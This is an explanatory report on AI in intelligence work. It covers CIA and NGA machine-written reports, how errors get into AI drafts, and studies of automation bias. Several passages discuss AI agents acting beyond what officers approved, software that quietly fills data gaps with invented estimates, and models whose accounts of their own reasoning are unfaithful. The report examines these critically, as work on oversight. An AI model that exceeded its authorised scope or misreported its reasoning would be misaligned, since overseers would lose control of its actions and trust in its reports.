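# AI in intelligence work: supporting analysts versus collecting autonomously

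## What analysts do, what collectors do, and where AI enters

Intelligence services gather information about foreign states, armed groups and other threats, and turn it into judgements for the officials who make policy. They use artificial intelligence (AI) for both tasks. Some systems give analysts material to judge, such as a translated phone call, a satellite photograph with the vehicles marked, or the first draft of a report. Others choose and carry out the steps that bring in new information, such as pointing a satellite or entering a computer network. The underlying technology is often the same and one product can do both jobs, so people tend to discuss the two uses as one. But a bad summary and an unwanted break-in are different kinds of mistake, and different people are usually responsible for them.

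### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence services describe their work as an intelligence cycle, in which they set questions, collect information, process it, analyse it and deliver the result to a decision-maker. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) counts five steps in *The intelligence cycle*. *How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's public guide to the 18 American intelligence organisations, adds evaluation as a sixth.

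Policymakers start the intelligence cycle by saying what they need to know. The service then tasks its collectors, which means telling a particular sensor, officer or system what to collect. Collection is obtaining information the service did not yet hold, though legal definitions differ on when this happens. The raw material might be an intercepted call in a regional dialect, a strip of radar imagery or an officer's notes of a conversation. Processing makes it usable by decoding, translating or cataloguing it. Analysts weigh the material, add context and write finished intelligence. The service delivers that to political leaders and commanders, who often ask more questions.

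The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American agencies, and ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists six collection disciplines. These four are the ones to know first:

- Human intelligence comes from people, mostly through officers who work openly, such as military attachés, and sometimes through spies.
- Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals, whether people or machines send them.
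- Imagery intelligence comes from pictures that cameras, radar and other sensors make.
- Open-source intelligence comes from material that anyone can obtain, such as newspapers, websites and commercial databases.

The remaining two are geospatial intelligence, which combines imagery with map data, and measurement and signature intelligence, which identifies objects from their distinctive physical characteristics.

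Analysts also help decide what gets collected. An analyst who notices that nobody has photographed a certain port since March can turn that gap into a new collection requirement. Collectors, in turn, do some analysis, such as deciding which informant to believe. For this reason *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners for The Cipher Brief, calls the clean separation of collection from analysis a fiction. That is a fair point about daily practice, but the distinction is still worth keeping because collection reaches outside the service. It involves flying over places, listening in, asking people questions or breaking in. The other side may notice any of these, whereas rereading a file carries no such risk.

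### Two questions about any system

Intelligence agencies already use AI at several stages of the cycle. The National Security Agency, which collects American signals intelligence, uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*, analysts can then sort through millions of intercepted communications and concentrate on the relevant fraction. Around 2020, *The Analytic Edge*, from the Washington research institute the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposed using software at an earlier stage, to search open sources for early signs of a crisis and help agencies decide where to direct their classified collection.

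Decision support is AI whose output goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support systems to the 1970s, when engineers built them from intricate decision trees; developers now train them on large volumes of data instead. Autonomous collection is AI that selects and carries out a step to obtain new information without a person approving that step. A camera that photographs a harbour every hour on a timer does not meet this definition, because it carries out the collection but does not select it.

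The terms "supporting analysts" and "collecting autonomously" combine two questions that are better asked separately: where in the intelligence cycle the system works, and whether it recommends a step or executes it. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) draws the same distinction for automation in general. It lists four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Within one system, designers can set each function at a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A satellite-planning tool, for example, might analyse old images and pick the next target without help, but leave an officer to give the order.

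Reduced to two stages and two degrees of authority, the possibilities look like this:

| | AI recommends | AI executes |
|---|---|---|
| **Processing and analysis** | Software drafts a summary of forty reports, and an analyst corrects it before anyone else reads it. | Software writes a daily summary and sends it to ministers, and no analyst reads it first. |
| **Collection** | Software proposes a photograph of an airfield, and an officer approves the order. | Software orders the photograph itself. |

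Decision support covers both kinds of recommendation, including the proposal to photograph the airfield, while autonomous collection covers only the photograph that the software orders itself. The summary that goes straight to ministers fits neither term and is easy to overlook because the service collects nothing new. The Cipher Brief reports that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

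Sorting software is harder to classify. When it ranks intercepted calls, it supports an analyst's decisions about the calls at the top of the list, but it in effect makes the decision itself for calls ranked so low that nobody will ever open them.

Wood and colleagues argue that people should name the type of military AI they mean, because a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. Being specific also helps when discussing AI in intelligence work. For example, a low error rate in translation is not evidence that a model can choose well where to point a satellite.

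### In the loop and on the loop

Officials usually describe human control in terms of a loop, a cycle of decision and action. A human in the loop must approve each consequential step. A human on the loop watches the system proceed by itself and can intervene. Some writers add a human out of the loop, who neither approves steps nor watches and intervenes.

Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on which process is being described. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a US Army lawyer's case against all such "loop" terms, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because she steers and chose to switch the system on. If the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead, she is on the loop, because the system brakes without her approval.

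Intelligence work has the same ambiguity, and it matters most when a person approves a mission and a machine works out the steps. DiNapoli's example is the uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside its fighters. Their possible missions include reconnaissance. A former Air Force secretary compared the human pilot to someone calling plays in football, but DiNapoli doubts that calling the play puts the pilot in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, goes further and considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

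An officer who approves a single step can see what the system is about to do and why, and can refuse that one action, while an officer who approves a whole mission decides before most of the relevant facts exist. Unless the order sets limits, "Find out whether this unit is moving" could lead to one photograph, three hundred photographs, or an intrusion into a telephone network. The difference between approving a step and approving a mission grows with AI agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps and choose each step themselves. Two legal writers whom DiNapoli cites pointed out in 2012 that a machine may go through its decision loop hundreds or thousands of times in a single mission.

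A person's presence also doesn't guarantee that they exercise any judgement. The US Army has an automatic gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that some critics already consider the human out of the loop. DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should drop the "loop" terminology and ask for "meaningful human control" over the whole system, from design and testing onwards. That is a fair response to officials who say "human in the loop" without specifying further. The terms are less harmful when applied to a named step, as in "in the loop for ordering images, on the loop for sorting them".

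People also overestimate what the phrase commits anyone to. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) notes that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite a nonexistent American rule requiring a human in the loop for such weapons. DiNapoli quotes the CIA's head of AI as saying that the agency understands "when it's important to have a human in the loop", but the remark doesn't specify which steps those are.

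### What a threat assessment contains

Much of this work is meant to produce threat assessments, which are judgements of what an adversary can do, what it intends and how likely it is to act. Each assessment includes a stated level of confidence.

An adversary's capabilities are easier to observe than its intentions. Launchers, fuel trucks and trained crews leave traces that sensors can detect, but intentions are in the heads of a few people, who may be undecided and can change their minds overnight. In 2005 the WMD Commission, which examined why American agencies had wrongly believed that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, told the president that the United States knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programmes of many dangerous adversaries and "even less" about their intentions. An AI system that becomes very good at counting launchers improves knowledge of capabilities but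 may not improve knowledge of intentions.

Likelihood is the chance that the event will happen. Confidence is how far the analyst trusts the basis for that estimate, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and her own grasp of the subject. Confidence can be high even when likelihood is not. For example, anyone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is only 50 percent.

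American analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which ties the words for likelihood to percentages:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
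| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Under the same directive, analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They must also separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change their minds. They must explain their confidence levels too. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University, and Congress responded in 2004 by ordering reviews of how well the agencies express uncertainty.

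The scale is coarse, so an analyst whose estimate moves from 58% to 78% will still write "likely". It also has critics among practitioners. One writer in The Cipher Brief calls it restrictive and cumbersome, and says that analysts seldom use it, partly because much of their best work happens in emails or phone calls. The directive was still on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* list in April 2026, under a notice that all such policies were under review.

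Scores from AI systems cannot be placed directly on this scale. If image software identifies a shape as a missile launcher with 90% confidence, that figure applies only to what the object is. A person still has to use that identification to judge how likely the launcher is to move tomorrow.

### One question, three arrangements

In this invented example, a government asks its intelligence service whether a rival's missile unit is preparing to leave its base. The service holds thirty recent reports, including an intercepted call about a fuel delivery, a human source's second-hand remark that the commander has cancelled leave, and local posts complaining about a closed road. The latest satellite image is four days old and shows the launchers in their sheds. Everyone agrees that the unit can move within hours, but it is unclear whether it intends to.

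AI that only summarises the reports saves the analyst most of a morning. She has the same evidence as before, but the software chooses what to keep in the summary. If it turns the second-hand remark into the flat statement that the commander has cancelled leave, she will treat a rumour as a fact, and may write "likely" where the reports supported "roughly even chance". She can correct this by opening the original report. Asking the software why it lost the caveat will help less. *After the Intelligence Cycle* warns that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a dependable record of how it reached its conclusion. Responsibility hardly shifts, since the analyst still answers for the judgement and her manager for releasing it. Summarising the reports also gives the rival nothing to notice.

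Suppose the software detects that the image is four days old and proposes a new one for tomorrow morning, which a collection officer approves or refuses. This is still decision support, but at the collection stage. The analyst gets fresher evidence, but the software has selected which gap to fill. It proposed the sheds, and she might have learned more from the railway yard where the unit loads its vehicles. The officer has to consider what the satellite will miss elsewhere while it photographs the sheds. His decision is recorded under his name, but how carefully he can review each proposal depends on his workload. If he receives 300 in an eight-hour shift, he has 96 seconds for each.

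In the last arrangement, an officer authorises the software to watch the base, and the software itself decides when to order an image. A good argument for this is that a launcher leaving at dawn may be hidden under trees by the time anyone approves a request at nine.

The analyst, though, now receives more images of whatever the software flags, and more images can make activity appear to increase. Suppose crews roll the launchers out for routine maintenance one day in five. With one image a week, she will see launchers in the open about once in five weeks. If the software flags the site and orders an image every day, she will see them about seven times in the same period, even though the unit's routine hasn't changed. American analysts made this mistake without AI before the Iraq war. They saw rising activity at suspected chemical sites and did not realise that increased imagery collection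 might explain it, according to the WMD Commission finding that OnTheIssues reproduces. An analyst working with self-tasking software therefore needs a log of every image it collected, including those that showed no launchers in the open.

The officer's position changes more than hers. He approved none of the individual images, so he cannot explain why the software took the fourth one. He can explain what he authorised: which area, which sensors, how many images, and when the software had to stop for approval. If he set no such limits, he can explain very little. Suppose his order covered drones as well as satellites, and the software sends a drone along the border on the eve of a summit. The rival's air defence crews may take it for the prelude to a strike, even though nobody in the service decided to send that signal.

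## AI assistants and machine-written reports at the CIA and NGA

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a speech in Washington about the agency's current and planned uses of AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, hosted the speech. Nearly all the uses he described as current or imminent are decision support for analysts, but his forecast for the next decade is harder to classify.

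### What Ellis announced

The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. That figure probably overstates the agency's daily use of AI, because Politico's account, which also appears in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), describes them as projects the CIA tested, such as translation and the processing of large datasets.

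Ellis said that within a couple of years all of the CIA's analytic platforms will have "AI co-workers" built in, using a classified form of generative AI. They will draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an assessment), edit for clarity, flag trends and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, the profession's rules on sourcing, reasoning and uncertainty. Ellis called these "basic tasks" and said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is a fair description of editing, but less so of drafting key judgments, which may be all that a hurried reader looks at. An analyst can reject a drafted conclusion, but she will have seen the software's answer before working out her own.

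Ellis expects that within a decade the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and its officers will manage teams of AI agents. These officers would be on the loop for most of what the agents do. Ellis added that "human beings are the ones making key decisions", and Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported that people would stay "looped into the process". Neither statement specifies which decisions people would make. The accounts of the speech also do not specify whether the agents would collect new information or only work through what the CIA already holds.

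The plans are a marked change from 2024. In September of that year, SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) described managers who had banned generative AI or restricted it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. SCSP thought these managers underestimated the technology. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that by mid-2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, was arguing that a "risk-free approach" to new technology doesn't exist and that the agency has to move fast. The CIA also turned its digital innovation office into a Directorate of Mission Systems, responsible for cybersecurity and data infrastructure, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026).

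According to Defense One, Ellis also warned against letting the "whims" of one supplier limit what the CIA can do with AI. He didn't name a company, but the Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to ease its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The CIA now wants several suppliers so that no one company can cut it off. This makes testing harder, because two models can make different mistakes with the same file. An analyst who has learned where one model tends to go wrong must also start again when the agency replaces it.

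### The first AI-generated report

Ellis's most widely repeated claim was that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The wording became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Politico called it the agency's first "autonomous" intelligence report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which credits Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Semafor published *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) on 17 April. None of these articles quotes Ellis as saying that nobody was involved.

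A report "generated by AI" could have been produced in several ways. An analyst might have chosen the documents, had software write them up and corrected the result line by line, which is ordinary decision support. Or a program might have chosen the documents, written the text and sent it out on a schedule without review, which fits neither decision support nor autonomous collection.

The CIA has not disclosed the report's subject, who read it, or who, if anyone, reviewed it. The type of document is also uncertain. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an account by someone who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources. If so, the document may have been raw reporting that passed on what a source said, rather than a threat assessment. The main risks would then be misquoting the source or revealing the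 source's identity, and a wrong forecast would be a minor concern. No other account confirms the link to the directorate, and *The Silent Revolution* is inconsistent about at least one number. It says the CIA doubled its reporting on foreign technology, then lists the change as a 200% increase, which would be a tripling.

Semafor also suggested that this may be the first intelligence report written without human involvement. That is doubtful, because another American agency had made a very similar claim ten months earlier.

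### Machine-generated products at the NGA

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses satellite and aerial imagery and makes maps. In June 2025 its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency was already sending out AI-generated products with the standard label "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. He suggested that no other American intelligence agency routinely used such a label. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that these products were circulating at the highest levels of government.

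The extent of his claim is unclear. He first said that "no human hands" take part in the template and the dissemination, which does not rule out a person having interpreted the image. He then called the products "100 percent machine-generated", but also said that a human may need to double-check a model used for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. These statements are compatible if NGA releases routine products unreviewed and holds higher-risk ones for review, but the agency has not published such a rule.

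The label is more precise than the speech. It contains a matrix showing whether a machine handled the exploitation of the image, which means extracting information from it, or the dissemination, which means sending the product to its readers. A report therefore gets a different marking if software counted the aircraft than if an analyst counted them and software emailed the result. Software fills in the label from information about the product. An NGA spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the agency could not release the label's full text or a picture of it.

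Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know what they were looking at so that they could ask questions. Someone at NGA has to be able to answer those questions, but NGA's public details don't mention a responsible officer. Readers also need to know how often the software is wrong, which the label "machine-generated" does not show. Readers who see the label on every page may also soon stop noticing it.

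Some of this automation predates chatbots. Whitworth (2024) noted that NGA had used computer vision, software that detects objects in images, for decades, and that it sometimes "renders automatic findings and text". A machine-generated product could be as simple as a caption that lists six aircraft on a runway, two more than yesterday. Anyone with access to the image can check that by counting, but they can't check in the same way whether the two extra aircraft mean that an attack is likely. NGA's experience with captions would therefore be weak evidence of how well the CIA's assistants will draft judgements.

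NGA is also moving towards more ambitious machine-written text. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, said that the agency had begun training leading commercial models on its own archive of reports. This should teach the models the vocabulary and format of NGA reporting, but it may also make their errors look more like finished reporting. By the time of the speech, NGA had accredited two AI models under a pilot scheme that sets standards for them.

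Most of the figures in that speech measure speed. NGA produced 7,500 maps of Latin America in about eight weeks, with new tools that make a map in 20 minutes. Preparing data on ports took 90% less time. One figure measures accuracy. The office that handles maritime safety messages made 35% fewer data-entry errors with a new processing system. This is an improvement, but data entry is clerical work in which the right answer is usually available.

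### How an error gets into a draft

The CIA has not published the design of its assistants, but software that answers questions from a collection of documents usually works the same way. The earlier example of the missile unit shows where it can fail. The analyst again wants to know whether the unit is preparing to leave its base, but this time she asks an assistant to search all the service's files and write the first draft.

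**Retrieval.** The software has already cut the files into passages and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with her question and gives the language model the closest matches, say the top twenty. In one report, a railway clerk mentions that someone has reserved flatcars for "agricultural machinery". The flatcars are actually for the launchers. Because the clerk's report mentions neither missiles nor the unit, it ranks forty-fifth and the model never receives it. The analyst can check every citation in the draft, find them all correct, and still not know that the most useful report is missing. The same thing happens when the relevant report is in a restricted file that the assistant isn't allowed to open.

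The model now condenses the twenty passages. Three of them mention a fuel delivery: an intercepted call, a report from an allied service and an item in a local newspaper. All three go back to the same lorry driver, who told his cousin, a reporter and an allied intelligence officer, but the draft states that three sources confirm the delivery. Analysts have long had to watch for this kind of false confirmation. They catch it by noticing suspiciously similar details, which a summary removes.

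**Draft judgement.** The model writes that the unit is "likely" to leave within the week. Under the American standard, "likely" means a probability of 55–80%, but the model may have used the word only because it often appears in assessments with this sort of evidence, without estimating any probability. If the analyst had started with a blank page, she would have had to consider other explanations for the fuel, such as a winter exercise. With a draft in front of her, she may only ask whether it is reasonable, and it will usually seem so, because language models write wrong explanations as fluently as right ones. How far people defer to such advice has to be measured by experiment.

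Software is well suited to part of the job of checking a draft against tradecraft standards. It can find a sentence that wrongly combines a confidence level with a degree of likelihood, or an assumption presented as fact. But if it checks only the draft and not the files behind it, it will miss both the railway clerk and the lorry driver, and the assessment can pass every test while resting on one man's gossip. A pass may even do harm if the analyst's manager takes it to mean that somebody has checked the evidence.

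The manager might try to test the draft by asking the assistant the same question again. He may get a different answer, because language models can vary their wording and conclusions between runs and new reports may have arrived since. The podcast Intel at the Edge devoted part of an episode to this repeatability problem and to whether analysts can cite AI in their products.

A log would help more than a second run. The Cipher Brief points out that, even without AI, the finished document does not come with a record of the alternatives an analyst considered or the biases she weighed. *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes making a searchable, auditable record of the work the main product. For the missile assessment, a useful log would contain the analyst's question, the twenty passages, the next fifty that missed the cut, the model version and her changes to its text. The manager could then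 find the railway clerk, if he had time to look. Analysts can now get machine-generated findings in seconds but still wait hours or days for other agencies to comment and for managers to approve, so a faster assistant mostly lengthens the queue for review.

According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite what AI gives them. Open questions include how much confidence to attach to a machine's findings and how to separate its synthesis from an analyst's own judgement. NGA's label makes that separation when a machine has done a whole step, but it would be much harder to apply to a paragraph that software drafted and an analyst partly rewrote. Intelligence Community Directive 505, on AI, also includes a labelling requirement.

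### OSIRIS and what a rival could learn from it

The CIA already has a tool, OSIRIS, that does some of this with unclassified material. It uses large language models to summarise open sources, and analysts can ask it further questions through a chatbot. Randy Nixon, a former director of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, argued that advances like these let the agencies turn to open sources before they use secret methods. OSIRIS summarises information that the service could obtain anyway, so in normal use it is decision support. But if a policymaker questions it directly, she gets an answer that no analyst has reviewed. The Cipher Brief welcomes this prospect and imagines an ambassador getting a "validated assessment" in the half hour before a meeting, but doesn't explain who would validate it.

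A rival can also plant false information in open sources. Anyone can publish a false report about a closed road, and a tool that collects thousands of local posts will pick it up. If a hundred posts repeat the report, they may look like wide agreement.

In November 2026 it emerged that the CIA, ODNI and NGA had discovered a breach of an unclassified system for analysing open-source information, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times. Press reports have not identified the system as OSIRIS. An ODNI official told CNN that the breach had not disrupted classified systems or critical capabilities, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). Investigators suspect that the intruders used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released earlier in the year.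 Early clues pointed to China, but officials had not confirmed who was responsible.

Even if the material in such a system is public, the questions analysts ask about it are not. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) notes that search histories, saved queries and analysts' notes could reveal what the agencies are tracking, although nobody has confirmed that the intruders obtained any. Chatbots probably increase this risk because analysts type full questions into them. An analyst could search for a port's name for many reasons, but asking whether the port could handle a particular class of submarine by spring reveals her theory and her deadline.

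### The argument inside the CIA's journal

CIA officers and other intelligence professionals have been debating where this use of AI should lead. Some of the debate is public, in unclassified extracts that the agency releases from its in-house journal. According to the disclaimer in *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), articles express their authors' views and complete issues may remain classified, so outsiders may be seeing only part of the debate.

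In *AI and expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin defines intelligence as a delegation in which decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot watch an enemy's missiles or sit in on a foreign cabinet themselves. These two functions correspond closely to collection and analysis. An AI assistant takes over some of the sense-making, and an autonomous collector takes over some of the sensing.

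AI extends an existing chain of delegation. A president has never been able to check most of what the CIA tells him, and he relies on it because it has a record, procedures and people he can question or dismiss. An analyst who relies on a model is in a similar position, except that she can't hold the model accountable. She remains responsible for work that she did not do and may be unable to reconstruct. The comparison therefore supports using AI only where she can check the result or where the agency has measured how often the model fails.

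William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, is more worried about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, he calls for rethinking the whole craft, with six forms of "software-defined intelligence" and new investments and policies to support them. This goes well beyond Ellis's plan to put assistants into existing platforms. Without change, he warns, the American agencies may become obsolete before they realise it. The danger is plausible, since a president who can get a quick answer from a commercial chatbot may not wait two days for a better one, but it is a stronger argument for speeding up review than for skipping it.

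The most far-reaching proposal, from December 2025, is *Emergent Intelligence* by Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), who all worked on digital strategy at the CIA. They want to replace the intelligence cycle with a continuous process in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time. AI would first automate repetitive work while officers verify its output, and later become an active collaborator. Eventually, teams of people and AI would help to steer what adversaries do, with AI that "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities to influence adversarial behavior". *Emergent Intelligence* acknowledges that this depends on substantial advances in the technology.

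They pay too little attention to one detail of the middle stage, which is that AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps". In intelligence, a gap is worth knowing about. If nobody has photographed the missile base for four days, the analyst should know that, because she may want to order a new image. If the software instead estimates where the launchers were on those days and adds the estimates to the file without anyone clearly marking them, she will see an unbroken record of launchers in their sheds and conclude that nothing has moved.

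The continuous process would also remove a check on collection. At present, an analyst who notices a gap asks for new collection, and somebody else can refuse. When the same system finds the gap and fills it, nobody has the chance to refuse unless designers build one in. An agency could move from decision support to autonomous collection without anyone having decided to. Grunspan and colleagues reserve "final decisionmaking" for people, but they also want teams to act within their mission without referring decisions upwards, and they do not specify which decisions count as final.

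Charles Russo, who writes a newsletter on intelligence and critical thinking, argues in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* (2026) that the ambition to influence adversaries blurs the line between analysing a situation and promoting a course of action. American analytic standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations and forbid shaping it for advocacy. Russo welcomes AI where it improves sourcing, clarifies uncertainty or tests assumptions.

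The missile unit shows why the objection is serious. Suppose a human-AI team spreads a rumour meant to keep the unit at its base, then reports that the unit is unlikely to leave. The team is judging its own work, so it has a reason to find that the rumour succeeded. Even if the team is honest, it can't easily tell what the commander would have done without the rumour, so it has learned less about his intentions.

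Grunspan and colleagues could reply that the CIA has carried out covert operations alongside analysis for most of its history. But it has kept the two staffs largely separate, which gives analysts some freedom to report that an operation isn't working. Russo's objection also applies much less to the continuous process itself, because a service could let AI collect and analyse without pause and never try to influence anyone. Such a service would avoid the charge of advocacy but would still need a person with the time and authority to refuse the next photograph.

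## Experiments on how people use machine advice

The CIA's plans assume that an analyst who reviews a machine's draft will correct its errors. But people can show automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led them to reject it. They can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence for relying on it.

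Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both resulted in deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings, led to three deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

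### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had to check the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

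People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

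These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. Taking advice was also often reasonable, because the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. The study is therefore better evidence about people who are unsure than about experts who abandon what they know. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

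Everyone in this experiment also answered before seeing any advice, so the results may understate how much an analyst who starts from a machine's draft would defer to it.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, and only when the advice came from the AI.

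| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it leaves out the rounds with correct advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. By that measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to make an error by following the machine's advice. The cadets' figure is imprecise because it comes from only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

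West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably helped, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, so they had less reason to take advice. The gap remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. A person's AI background also had no significant effect in the model, which does not fit well with the idea that knowing about AI protects people. However, a model that tests for a steady rise or fall could miss an effect that rises and then falls, like the one in the earlier study.

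The last row is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues suggest. They conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, but in most of the 229 supposed rejections, the advice probably agreed with the cadet's first answer. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds in all, and four of the nine experimental conditions used AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. About half of the 516, or 258, would have had correct advice. If the cadets did as well as in practice, they were already right in about 200 of these and had nothing to change.

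The experiment also can't measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine didn't mention it. In the missile example, the assistant never showed the analyst the railway clerk's report about the flatcars. A reviewer who is excellent at rejecting false statements could still approve that draft.

### Israeli personnel and senior American officers

Soldiers can also be too reluctant to use a machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a real AI system that recommends military targets. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. This contrasts with press reports that operators approved real targets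 within seconds, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably incorrect.

The result may not apply to analysts. Someone who approves a strike can see that civilians may die, and so has a strong reason to hesitate. An analyst who accepts a sentence about a fuel delivery sees no such risk, even if the sentence later contributes to a decision to strike. Analysts may therefore be least cautious at the stage when an error is easiest to correct.

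Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust AI in a large war. The American military draws its generals and admirals from this group. In October 2023, each officer rated nine hypothetical AI systems. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including purpose, accuracy, degree of human control, civilian deaths and regulation.

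On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The officers trusted AI more for intelligence collection (0.68) than for strikes. The heaviest civilian casualties reduced trust the most, to 0.47. International regulation raised trust, and Lushenko suggests that approval from Congress may help because it shields commanders from blame. If so, some of what officers report as trust in the machine may be confidence that someone else will be blamed for its mistakes.

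The survey recorded officers' opinions, and none of them had to act on a machine's advice. One wrote that he would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". A person can sincerely believe this and still, after reviewing dozens of AI drafts in a day, approve the next one without opening its sources.

### Analysts and machine-written reports

Reviewing a report takes much longer than identifying an aircraft, which takes seconds and has a right answer. An analyst also can't look up the correct version of a report. *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to study this kind of review. It presents a system that writes situation reports from news articles, designed with the help of ten analysts who had government and military experience.

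SmartBook groups news stories into major events within two-week periods. A language model then proposes questions about each event, such as whether Russia was positioning forces for further action in Ukraine. The software finds relevant claims in the articles and writes a short answer to each question, with links to the sources.

Eight of the ten analysts judged AI by roughly the standards they would apply to a colleague. Six of the ten were content to let it do much of the work, and compared their role to reviewing a junior colleague's writing. The other four wanted substantial control, including over which sources the system used.

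Reviewers found that over 80% of the questions sought strategic information and over 90% of the summaries contained tactically useful material. They consistently preferred the summaries to those written by a language model with web search. An expert analyst then edited the summaries until she considered them acceptable. She removed less than 2.5% of the text and spent most of her effort adding evidence.

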